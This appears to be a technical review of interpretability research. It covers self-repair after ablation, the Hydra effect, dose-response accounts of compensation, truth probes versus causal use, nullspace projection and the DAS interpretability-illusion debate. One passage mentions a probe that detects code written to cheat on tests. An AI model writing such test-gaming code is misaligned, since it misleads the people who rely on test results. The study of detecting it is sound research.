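*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice exam. The model chose the right letter 68 percent of the time on the full benchmark, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 percent, about chance. The larger model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, so there were 5,200 components to patch at the last token alone. The researchers therefore began with projections.

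If $w_t$ is the unembedding column of letter $t$ and $\bar w$ is the average of the columns for A, B, C and D, the direct effect of component $c$ on letter $t$ is

$$D_c(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(w_t - \bar w)\cdot o_c.$$

Subtracting $\bar w$ serves the same purpose as using a logit difference, since it removes whatever raises all four letters equally.

The formula treats $\sigma$, the scale of the final normalisation, as a constant, but removing the component changes $\sigma$ and so rescales every other component's contribution. Lieberum and colleagues found that patching a single component usually changed $\sigma$ very little, because the last few layers account for most of the stream's size. They warn that zeroing components in those layers may make the approximation fail.

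Averaged over 128 questions from six topics, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80 percent of all the positive direct effect. The researchers then patched each of the 45 separately, inserting its activation from a question with a different right answer and recording the change in that answer's logit. These total effects followed the direct effects only loosely, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

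The shortfall is striking because this patch should give a larger number than the direct effect if later components do not respond. If a head raises the right letter's logit by 0.6 and lowers each of the others by 0.2, its direct effect is 0.6. Patching it from a question whose answer is C into one whose answer is A moves its contribution to C from −0.2 to 0.6, a change of 0.8. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation, but they suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, or that the gap may come from mixing activations from two prompts or from holding $\sigma$ fixed.

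Head 18 of layer 24 (L24 H18) showed the opposite pattern, with a total effect far above its direct effect. It attends from the last token to the text of the right answer and copies information about it to that token. Later heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, use this information in their queries to find the matching letter, then copy that letter to the output. Patching L24 H18 therefore changes where these heads attend. One of them, L40 H62, had the largest direct effect in the model.

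L24 H18 was among the 45 only because it also had some direct effect. Still, the 45 were well chosen as a group, since patching them all together recovered most of the model's accuracy on these questions.

### Accounting for the gap

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, split the effect of replacing a head's output into the parts that make it up:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Delta D_c + \sum_{j\ \text{later}} \Delta D_j + \Delta_{\text{norm}}.$$

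The first term is the change in the head's own direct effect. The sum covers changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, and the last term is the effect of the change in $\sigma$. Self-repair is everything after the first term:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta D_c.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token, replacing its output with one from unrelated text usually brings that effect close to zero, so $\Delta D_c$ is about −0.5. If the token's logit then falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

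Rushing and Nanda call it downstream breakage when the later terms add to the loss instead of offsetting it. L24 H18 resembles this case, since most of the change comes from heads that depend on it.

The head in the example adds 0.5 directly in the intact model, while 0.2 measures how much the output depends on having the head. Rushing and Nanda doubt that there is a single "true effect" when the two numbers differ.

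### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, which take over when the name movers are ablated, were among the earliest examples of self-repair. Researchers first thought the two groups were different kinds of component, but according to Rushing and Nanda, the backup heads copy names on more general text even with nothing ablated. They also start copying if given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups may therefore respond to the same signal, which the name movers usually use up first. This evidence is only suggestive, because giving a late head an earlier stream amounts to zeroing every component in between.

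McGrath and colleagues found something similar for whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token, they measured each layer's projection onto the model's preferred answer, and then how far that answer's logit fell when they ablated the layer. Ablation should lower the logit by at least the size of the projection, since it can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers it lowered the logit by less, and the two measures were poorly correlated outside the late layers.

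To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's projection, ablated one layer and recorded the projections again. In their examples, ablating attention layer 18 increased attention layer 20's contribution to the answer's logit, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. Later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it by less. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The compensation was usually partial.

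This model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training and so encourages redundancy. Dropout therefore can't explain the model's self-repair.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data. They replaced each head's output with one from an unrelated passage. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. The same pattern appeared in other model families, including GPT-2 and Llama, mostly in later layers.

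Self-repair varied widely around these averages, even for a single head. On some tokens, later components repaired almost none of the loss, while on others they repaired more than all of it, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Head L20H14 of Pythia-410M often had a sizeable direct effect, but that effect was almost no help in predicting the result of ablating the head. Multiplying every projection by a fixed factor, such as 0.4, would therefore not turn these projections into ablation effects.

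### Repair by normalisation

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair too. This is odd, because Pythia runs the attention and the MLP of each layer side by side, so no head or MLP comes after them. That leaves only the final normalisation. If $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma'$ after the ablation, then for a last-layer head

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta D_c.$$

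Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the stream so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21. Direct logit attribution treats $\sigma$ as constant, but here a 2 percent change in it offsets more than half of the head's effect.

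Rushing and Nanda offer an intuitive reason for the shrinkage. When a head strongly predicts the right token, other components probably do too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, and replacing it with an unrelated one does not restore the length. Among the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, $\sigma$ fell on 91 percent under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

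How much this matters depends on the metric. Normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it restores much less of a logit difference. In the indirect object task, where the average logit difference is 3.56, the same 2 percent would restore only 0.07.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100 percent, which turns negative shares into zeros and can inflate the average. They treat the figure as a rough indication. In places they also describe it as 30 percent of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example with 0.5 and 0.2, the direct effect is 0.5 and the repair is 0.3, so 30 percent of the direct effect is 0.15, or half of the repair.

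### Neurons that write against a head

The MLPs that lowered the answer's logit in Chinchilla 7B suggest another mechanism, erasure, in which a later neuron counteracts a head's output. Removing the head then removes the counteracting output too, which made up for half of the lost effect in the earlier toy component with $M(a) = a - \max(0, a-1)$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they traced much of it to small numbers of neurons. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of the lost effect on more than 40 percent of the tokens where head L30H8 had its largest direct effects.

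The helpful neurons change from prompt to prompt. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suspect that when they ablate a head, about 40 percent of the layer's neurons shift slightly in both directions, and that these shifts largely cancel. If so, selecting only the top few neurons can make them appear to repair more than the whole layer does. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation of self-repair unlikely, because normalisation, erasure and backup heads all contribute.

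### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation after all. They propose that later units respond to a component in proportion to its signal in both the intact and the damaged model, so ablation reveals this response but does not trigger it.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. The metric was the average logit of the right verdict words minus that of the wrong ones. In each model, setting just one or two neurons to their values from the partner statement reduced the total effect by 53 to 57 percent. They call these neurons the core.

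They then put every possible replacement for a core neuron on one scale. If its activation is $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on the partner, with midpoint $m$, then setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

The dose is +1 at the neuron's own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of $2(3-0)/(1-5) = -1.5$, which is past the −1 that corresponds to the false statement's value. Zeroing it on the false statement gives +1.5, which strengthens the signal that zeroing was supposed to delete.

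Mean ablation is no safer. If the activation averages 3 over the dataset, mean ablation gives this pair a dose of 0. In another pair, with activations of 3.6 and 3.4, the same replacement gives a dose of −5 because the two activations are so close together. Standard ablations therefore apply doses that the researcher didn't choose and that vary from prompt to prompt.

To see how a later unit $r$ responds, Ahmad and colleagues fixed the dose and measured $E_r$, the amount by which the verdict margin falls when $r$ takes the value it has on the partner statement under the corresponding dose. They found that

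$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not vary with the core's signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is the unit's response to that signal. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay that passes the signal on.

The units were neurons and other single directions within heads and MLPs. Ahmad and colleagues selected them from the models' weights because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed significance.

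That count shows that most of the units respond, and a separate test supports a linear response. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked it against the response measured at +½ and −½. The median error was within 9 percent of a unit's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. The response levels off past −1, so they claim linearity only for doses between −1 and +1. Zero ablation in the example above falls outside that range.

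Under the law, the head whose direct effect is 0.5 can be interpreted differently. If the head contributes $0.5\lambda$ to the logit and a later neuron contributes $-0.3\lambda$, they add up to 0.2 in the intact model, where the dose $\lambda$ is 1. At a dose of 0, both contributions vanish and the logit falls by 0.2. On this interpretation, the "repair" of 0.3 is the neuron's negative contribution disappearing along with the head's positive one.

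### One cause or several?

This is the erasure mechanism again, now with a measured response curve. Deleting a component tests only one point on that curve. If a unit switched on only once the signal was lost, its curve would be flat and then rise, but these units don't show that pattern. Units whose input weights align more closely with the core's output also tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the coupling is built into the weights, although the same alignment predicts a unit's effect in the intact model about as well.

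However, a negative slope does not prove that a unit opposes the core in the intact model. With $\text{own}_r = 0.3$ and $\gamma_r = -0.3$, a unit contributes nothing at a dose of +1 and 0.3 at a dose of 0. It fits the law perfectly, but it looks like a backup that becomes active only when the signal is removed. Some of the units that Ahmad and colleagues selected did oppose the verdict in the intact models, but others were inert. In GPT-2 Small, their intervention could reach ten heads in the indirect object circuit, and seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. The sign of the slope alone cannot show whether these seven heads stop opposing the core when the signal is removed or start acting as backups.

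Uncontrolled doses cannot explain all the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. In the example, a dose of $\lambda$ changes the head's contribution by $0.5(\lambda - 1)$ and the neuron's by $-0.3(\lambda - 1)$, so the neuron repairs 60 percent of the loss at every dose. The repaired share can vary between tokens only if the coefficients vary or different neurons respond. Rushing and Nanda found that the helpful neurons change from prompt to prompt, which suggests that different neurons respond.

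The two papers also give different estimates of how much normalisation contributes. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, compared with an estimate of 30 percent for heads replaced with unrelated text. The lower figure does not count against the higher one, because Ahmad and colleagues exchanged one natural value of a neuron for another, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. They also measured a difference between logits, which is less sensitive to rescaling than a single logit.

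For now, the view that self-repair has several causes fits the evidence better. The dose account convincingly describes erasure, but only on one true-or-false task, measured at one answer token, in units selected for their vocabulary. Testing it on the million tokens from The Pile would first require defining a dose for ordinary text, which has no paired text with the opposite answer.

### Retrieval heads with large projections

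In the Chinchilla study, the group of components with the largest projections mattered when patched together. But Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, found heads for which a large projection was not enough. They studied how models find a fact in a long text when the question is worded differently from the fact. For example, the text may mention the Eiffel Tower when the answer is a person's name, Yuki.

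They split each head's projection by the position it reads from. If the head gives position $j$ an attention weight $\alpha_j$, and $W_O v_j$ is the vector it would write from there, the contribution to the answer $y$ is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\; w_y \cdot W_O v_j.$$

A head's score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the fact, minus the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text. In the paper's example, a 12-token fact contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or about 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is about 4.5.

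Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero, while ablating random heads made little difference. Removing heads that write the answer could destroy it whether or not those heads retrieve anything, so Gema and colleagues also ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores. They report that these heads contribute just as strongly to the answer's logit, but mainly from text outside the fact. Ablating them left performance near the baseline in all six models.

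The control is weaker evidence against the sceptic's objection than it seems. The ablation replaced each head's query with an average query, which spreads the head's attention roughly evenly but leaves its values and output weights intact. A head that draws its contribution from all over the text could therefore still make much of that contribution. A head can also have a very negative score because its output counts against the answer when it attends to the fact, so removing it should not be expected to hurt performance. Showing that a large projection is dispensable would require replacing the heads' outputs and checking that the projection had disappeared.

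In a more direct comparison with activation patching of single heads, the projection's ten highest-scoring heads included only two of patching's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Both methods favoured late layers in both models, but in Gemma-3-12B the projection also singled out several heads in the first layer that patching did not. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or other heads may compensate when a researcher patches only one. Gema and colleagues therefore treat their top 50 heads as important collectively and do not claim that each is important alone.

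They also tried correcting the projection with a tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer that approximates what the remaining layers do on average. In Gemma-3-27B, this correction ranked two heads in layer 11 higher, which the plain projection had ranked too low. No linear map can identify a head whose output favours the answer only after a later MLP transforms it.

### Bounding the error of a projection

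Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, asked how far a sum of projections can be from the effect of an intervention. They gave Pythia-410M sequences of the letters B and C and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. For a set of heads $H$, let $F(H)$ be the change in their summed projections between the two counts. Let $N(H)$ be the part of the change in preference that disappears when all the heads in the set are zeroed at the last token. Then

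$$N(H) = F(H) - \xi(H), \qquad |N(H) - F(H)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ whenever } \ |\xi(H)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The same bound holds for patching if the residual for patching is also at most $\varepsilon$. Since $\xi$ is defined as whatever the projections leave out, the theorem shows only that the error is small if the omitted part is small. It does not establish whether a projection is accurate. For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 and an ablation effect of 0.2, $\xi$ is 0.3, which is exactly the self-repair.

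The projections in this paper also omit the division by $\sigma$, so $\varepsilon$ has to cover the resulting error. If $\sigma$ were 4, the head's score would be 2.0 and the mismatch 1.8. A constant factor like this doesn't change a ranking, but it makes the bound much looser.

The bound is more informative about relative errors. Li and colleagues score a set by the share of the original change that it removes or restores, and the error in that share is at most $\varepsilon$ divided by the size of the original change. The preference changed by only 0.239 when all the Bs came first, compared with 3.184 in shuffled sequences. A mismatch of 0.1 could shift the score by 42 percentage points in the first case and by 3 in the second.

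They sampled 500 sets of heads for each ordering of the letters and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between $F$ and the ablation effect, and 0.76 to 0.88 between $F$ and the patching effects. They did not measure $\varepsilon$, and they point out that a correlation is not an error bound.

Choosing a set of heads by their projections nevertheless worked slightly better than choosing it by patching heads one by one. Each score in the next table is the share of the change removed by ablating the set plus the share restored by patching it, so a perfect set would score 2. Sets in the same row have the same number of heads.

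| Order of letters | Ranked by projection | Ranked by single-head patching | Heads tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1.880 | 1.865 | 1.880 |
| All Cs first | 1.352 | 1.285 | 1.414 |
| Alternating | 1.765 | 1.695 | 1.830 |
| Shuffled | 1.611 | 1.520 | 1.689 |

Self-repair may be part of the reason, because it lowers the single-head patching score of any head that has a good substitute. Projections don't measure this compensation, so they may better predict the effect of replacing the head and its substitute together. However, the comparison favours projections in two ways. Li and colleagues had already used projections to narrow the candidates from 384 heads to 192, and they intervened only at the last token, where a head can write directly to the output. The method in the last column found the best sets. It adds heads one at a time and tests each candidate together with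 those already chosen.

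## Directions that can be read but may not be used

Direct logit attribution uses a direction taken from the model's output weights. Researchers also learn directions from data, usually with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. For example, to find out whether a model represents the truth of a statement, they collect activations for true and false statements and fit a weight vector $w$ so that the projection $w\cdot h$ of an activation $h$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe works on new statements, information about truth is present along $w$. But the fitting never involves the later layers, so an accurate probe does not show that the model uses this information.

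### Presence and use

Suppose the later layers are linear, so that the metric is $M = g\cdot h$ for some fixed vector $g$. Patching along a direction replaces only the activation's projection onto that direction and leaves the rest alone. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 and $\delta$ is the difference between the two prompts' activations, the effect is

$$(\delta\cdot v)\,(v\cdot g).$$

The first factor is how much the projection onto the direction changes between the prompts, and the second is how strongly the later layers respond to the direction. A probe only requires the first to be large.

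For example, an activation might have two coordinates, equal to $(3, 1)$ for a true statement and $(-3, -1)$ for a false one. If $g = (0, 2)$, the later layers use only the second coordinate, so $M$ is 2 for the true statement and −2 for the false one. Replacing the true statement's whole activation with the false one's changes $M$ by −4.

| Direction | Change in projection | Response of later layers | Effect |
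|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ | −5.66 | 1.41 | −8 |

A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies both statements correctly, with three times the margin of a probe that uses only the second, but patching along the first coordinate has no effect. Patching along the diagonal direction moves $(3, 1)$ to $(-1, -3)$. This has twice the effect of replacing the whole activation, because the patch transfers part of the large change in the unused first coordinate to the second, which the model uses.

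### Which features carry a truth probe's effect

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to respond incorrectly to factual statements with a single "True" or "False", and used the logit difference between the two words as the metric. The probe's direction $w$, taken from layer 20 activations, separated true from false statements almost perfectly.

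To see what the probe responds to, they used a sparse autoencoder that breaks the activation into 16,384 features. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i$ that varies with the input, so the probe's output is roughly

$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

The researchers ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$, and separately by the average size of the metric's gradient with respect to $f_i$. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance. They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation, and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

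| Removed from the activation | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 most aligned features | 6.8% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.7% | 0.00 |

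The shifts come from a separate set of runs, as do the flip rates in the second and fifth rows. In those runs, the most aligned features flipped 6.1 percent of answers.

The truth direction affects the model's answers, but a feature's alignment with it is a poor guide to whether that feature matters. Removing the features high in both rankings flips about two-thirds as many answers as removing the whole direction. Removing the most aligned features flips little more than a third as many, even though it takes away more than twice as much of the activation's length.

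A feature's output has length $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ along $w$, but the alignment score leaves out the activation $f_i$. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 10 adds 1. For the set in the second row, which takes activation into account, Tiwari and colleagues trained a weight for every feature so that a small number of features would reproduce the probe's output, and kept the top 16. Only three of these were among the 16 most aligned, and removing the whole set flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction.

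The gradient ranking leaves out the activation too. Attribution patching would multiply the gradient by $f_i$, the amount the activation changes when a researcher removes the feature, so the 5.4 percent result does not show how well that method works.

Tiwari and colleagues describe the shift in the probe's output as inversely related to the change in behaviour. This is true when comparing the most aligned features with those high in both rankings, but the set of features in the second row has both the largest shift and the most flips.

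It is less clear that these features work by representing whether each statement is true. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues see this consistency as a sign of causal control. However, the same pattern would appear if the removal pushed all answers towards "False" by the same amount, particularly as the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements. Subtracting a feature completely is a form of zero ablation, so it also removes whatever the feature contributes equally to true and false statements. Mean ablation would help separate the two explanations.

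The features' effects can also cancel each other out. Removing 96 features from the overlap of two longer rankings flipped 31 percent of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10 percent.

The method also depends on the autoencoder capturing what the probe detects. For a second probe, which detects code written to cheat on tests, the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 percent of the probe's margin, and removing features hardly changed the probe's predictions on the real activations. The main results come from one layer of one model.

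### Fitting the probe again

Removing the truth direction left 82 percent of the answers unchanged. This suggests that the model seldom needs information about whether a statement is true, but only if the removal deleted that information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether it did by training a new probe on the activations after the removal.

Jiang mainly studied small four-layer models, including transformers and recurrent networks, on tasks where the right internal state is known at every step. In Parity, the model tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of ones. In S3, it tracks the order of three objects as they change places, and in Dyck, it tracks how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. Jiang projected the probe's direction out of the activation,

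$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat w)\,\hat w,$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. The new probe was about as accurate as the old one. In 58 of 60 trained models, accuracy after the removal was within 2 percentage points of the original.

Jiang explains this with two coordinates that both hold the answer $y$, so that $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first coordinate, removing what it reads leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe then fails, but a new one can read the second coordinate. If the later layers use the first coordinate, performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they use the second, performance doesn't change, even though the model may depend completely on the information. So the size of the drop doesn't show whether the model depends on the information.

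Removing the direction reduced a model's accuracy by close to a third on Dyck. In the main results, the loss on Parity and S3 was between 0 and 4.9 percent. Jiang confirmed that removing other directions with similar variance does little harm, so a large drop shows that the model is sensitive to this particular direction. That is a narrower claim than saying the model needs the information.

Removing a direction can also lower accuracy only slightly because the activation barely varies along it. Before fitting a probe, researchers often rescale each coordinate to the same variance. They then convert the probe's weights back by dividing them by the original standard deviations, so a coordinate that barely varies can dominate the direction. In a fine-tuned version of Mamba-130M, a pretrained recurrent model, the direction for Parity carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it barely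 changed the activation and lowered accuracy by 0.02 percent, so we can learn almost nothing about the model from that drop.

### Removing every readable direction

Jiang's alternative is iterative nullspace projection, an existing method that removes directions until no linear probe works:

1. Fit a probe and project its direction out of the activations.
2. Fit a new probe to what remains and project out its direction as well.
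3. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or until the number of directions reaches a fixed limit.
4. Run the model with all these directions removed at once, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

This reversed the conclusion for Parity and S3. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the models lost 78 to 98 percent of their accuracy above chance, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 4 percent. Mamba-2, another recurrent architecture, is the clearest case. On Parity, bringing a new probe down to 51.7 percent accuracy, where chance is 50, required removing 66 directions on average, and the model then lost 97 percent of its accuracy above chance.

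These figures may overstate the reversal, because an appendix gives larger losses for single directions on Parity, 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer. The erasure was also often incomplete. In the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, a new probe still identified parity with 86 percent accuracy after the maximum of 100 directions had been erased, yet the model had lost almost all of its accuracy above chance. That drop shows that the model relied on some of the 100 directions. By Jiang's own standard, it does not show that the model needed the parity information, because much of that information was still readable.

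On Dyck, every combination reached the limit of 100 directions. Since the activations have only 128 dimensions, removing even 100 random directions caused a loss of 31 to 64 percent. The comparison is fairer at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83 percent, compared with 4 percent when random directions were removed.

One Mamba model trained on Parity gave the opposite result. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance accuracy but did not hurt the model's performance. Jiang cautions that the method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so information may survive in a nonlinear form. But the directions were removed at the model's last layer, where little computation remains to decode such a form, so the probe may have missed something.

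A probe may also work best at a different layer from the one where its direction matters most. In a version of Pythia-160M fine-tuned on Dyck, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction lowered the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, where removing its direction lowered the model's accuracy by less than 1 point, compared with 46 points at layer 19.

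### Patching through a dormant direction

Jiang's result concerns interventions that leave the information in place. Patching along a direction can also go wrong by changing the output through a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It can arise with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching has the intended effect on the output.

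Let $n$ and $d$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The activation's projection onto $n$ differs between the two prompts, but later layers do not respond to it, so $n\cdot g = 0$. The direction $d$ is dormant. Later layers would respond to it, but the activation's projection onto it is the same for both prompts, so $\delta\cdot d = 0$. Patching along either one alone therefore has no effect. But patching along their sum, $v = (n + d)/\sqrt2$, gives

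$$(\delta\cdot v)(v\cdot g) = \tfrac12\,(\delta\cdot n)(d\cdot g).$$

The change comes from $n$ and the response from $d$, so the patch can have a large effect even though neither direction plays a part in the model's normal response to the change of prompt.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its three neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron doesn't affect the output and the second is dormant (always 0), so the third normally determines the output. Suppose $x$ is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the sum of the first two neurons' directions. The neurons change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2 + 1 = 5$. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third neuron is still at 1.

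### An MLP outside the circuit

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to find a direction for the S-inhibition heads' signal about the repeated name's position. They did this once in the residual stream after layer 8 and once in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order and measured the share of the logit difference that disappeared. A value above 100 percent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

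| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its effective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its unused part | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's 3,072 neurons affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on anything later. The effective part of a direction is what remains after removing its component in those dimensions. No part of the residual stream is cut off from all later components in this way, so the researchers called a direction there effective if it could influence the queries of the three name movers.

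The direction in the residual stream passes the test, since patching its effective part has a similar effect to patching the whole activation. The direction in the MLP depends heavily on its unused part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Along the direction that the name movers use, the MLP's output hardly varied with the position of the names before the patch but varied strongly after it. The researchers found a direction with a larger effect in an MLP with random weights, so the effect does not require anything that the MLP has learned.

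Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. The MLP takes the signal between those components as input, so its neuron activations vary with that signal, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction of the residual stream. This would also explain why Hase and colleagues found that fact editing works at layers where causal tracing shows little effect, since an edit can create a new route through an MLP whether or not the fact was stored there.

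### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this geometry is common. But they see it as an ordinary property of information spread over many neurons, and they reject the word "illusion".

Their main argument is that the correct direction in the toy network, the third neuron $(0, 0, 1)$, fails the same test. Its effective part, which lies along the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When $x$ is 1 and the other input is 5, patching along the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the effective part raises it only to 1.8, a fifth of that change.

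This calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector removes the discrepancy and returns the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the discrepancy larger. The test still fails in this network, because the misleading direction now passes too. With a single output, the effective parts of all directions that have any effect differ only in length and sign. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. The toy network is therefore unsuitable for judging the test. In a real MLP with 768 outputs, effective parts can point in many different directions, so the test is more informative.

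Wu and colleagues also object that patching along the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing. They note that a fall of about 50 percent in the logit difference can be trivial, as when a probability goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, which means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing it by 46.7 percent would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Since several heads contribute to the output of this circuit, one component with that much influence would normally count as important.

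Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only produce one particular answer. The name experiment avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names and templates. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), a conference version of the paper, says that the effect seems strongest when the direction overfits a small dataset. Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply.

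Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and agreed with Makelov and colleagues that the MLP carries hardly any information about position, while the residual stream after layer 8 carries a lot. The two groups disagree about whether a direction like the one in the MLP is a false finding or a real but unusual fact about the network. The mathematics does not settle this. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the toy network a change of coordinates makes the misleading direction the correct one and turns the third neuron into a combination of unused and dormant parts. They treat heads and MLPs as the natural units of a model, and argue that strong signals in so many MLPs are unlikely to cancel almost exactly. That is reasonable for the layer 8 MLP, given the result with random weights, but it is a judgement about which explanation is simpler. Their narrower warning, that a successful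 patch along a trained direction does not show that the model normally uses it, still holds after the reply.

There is still no settled way to recognise such cases in general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from a model's natural activations into harmless ones and pernicious ones, which can activate hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the earlier paper left open how to tell the two kinds apart, and that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

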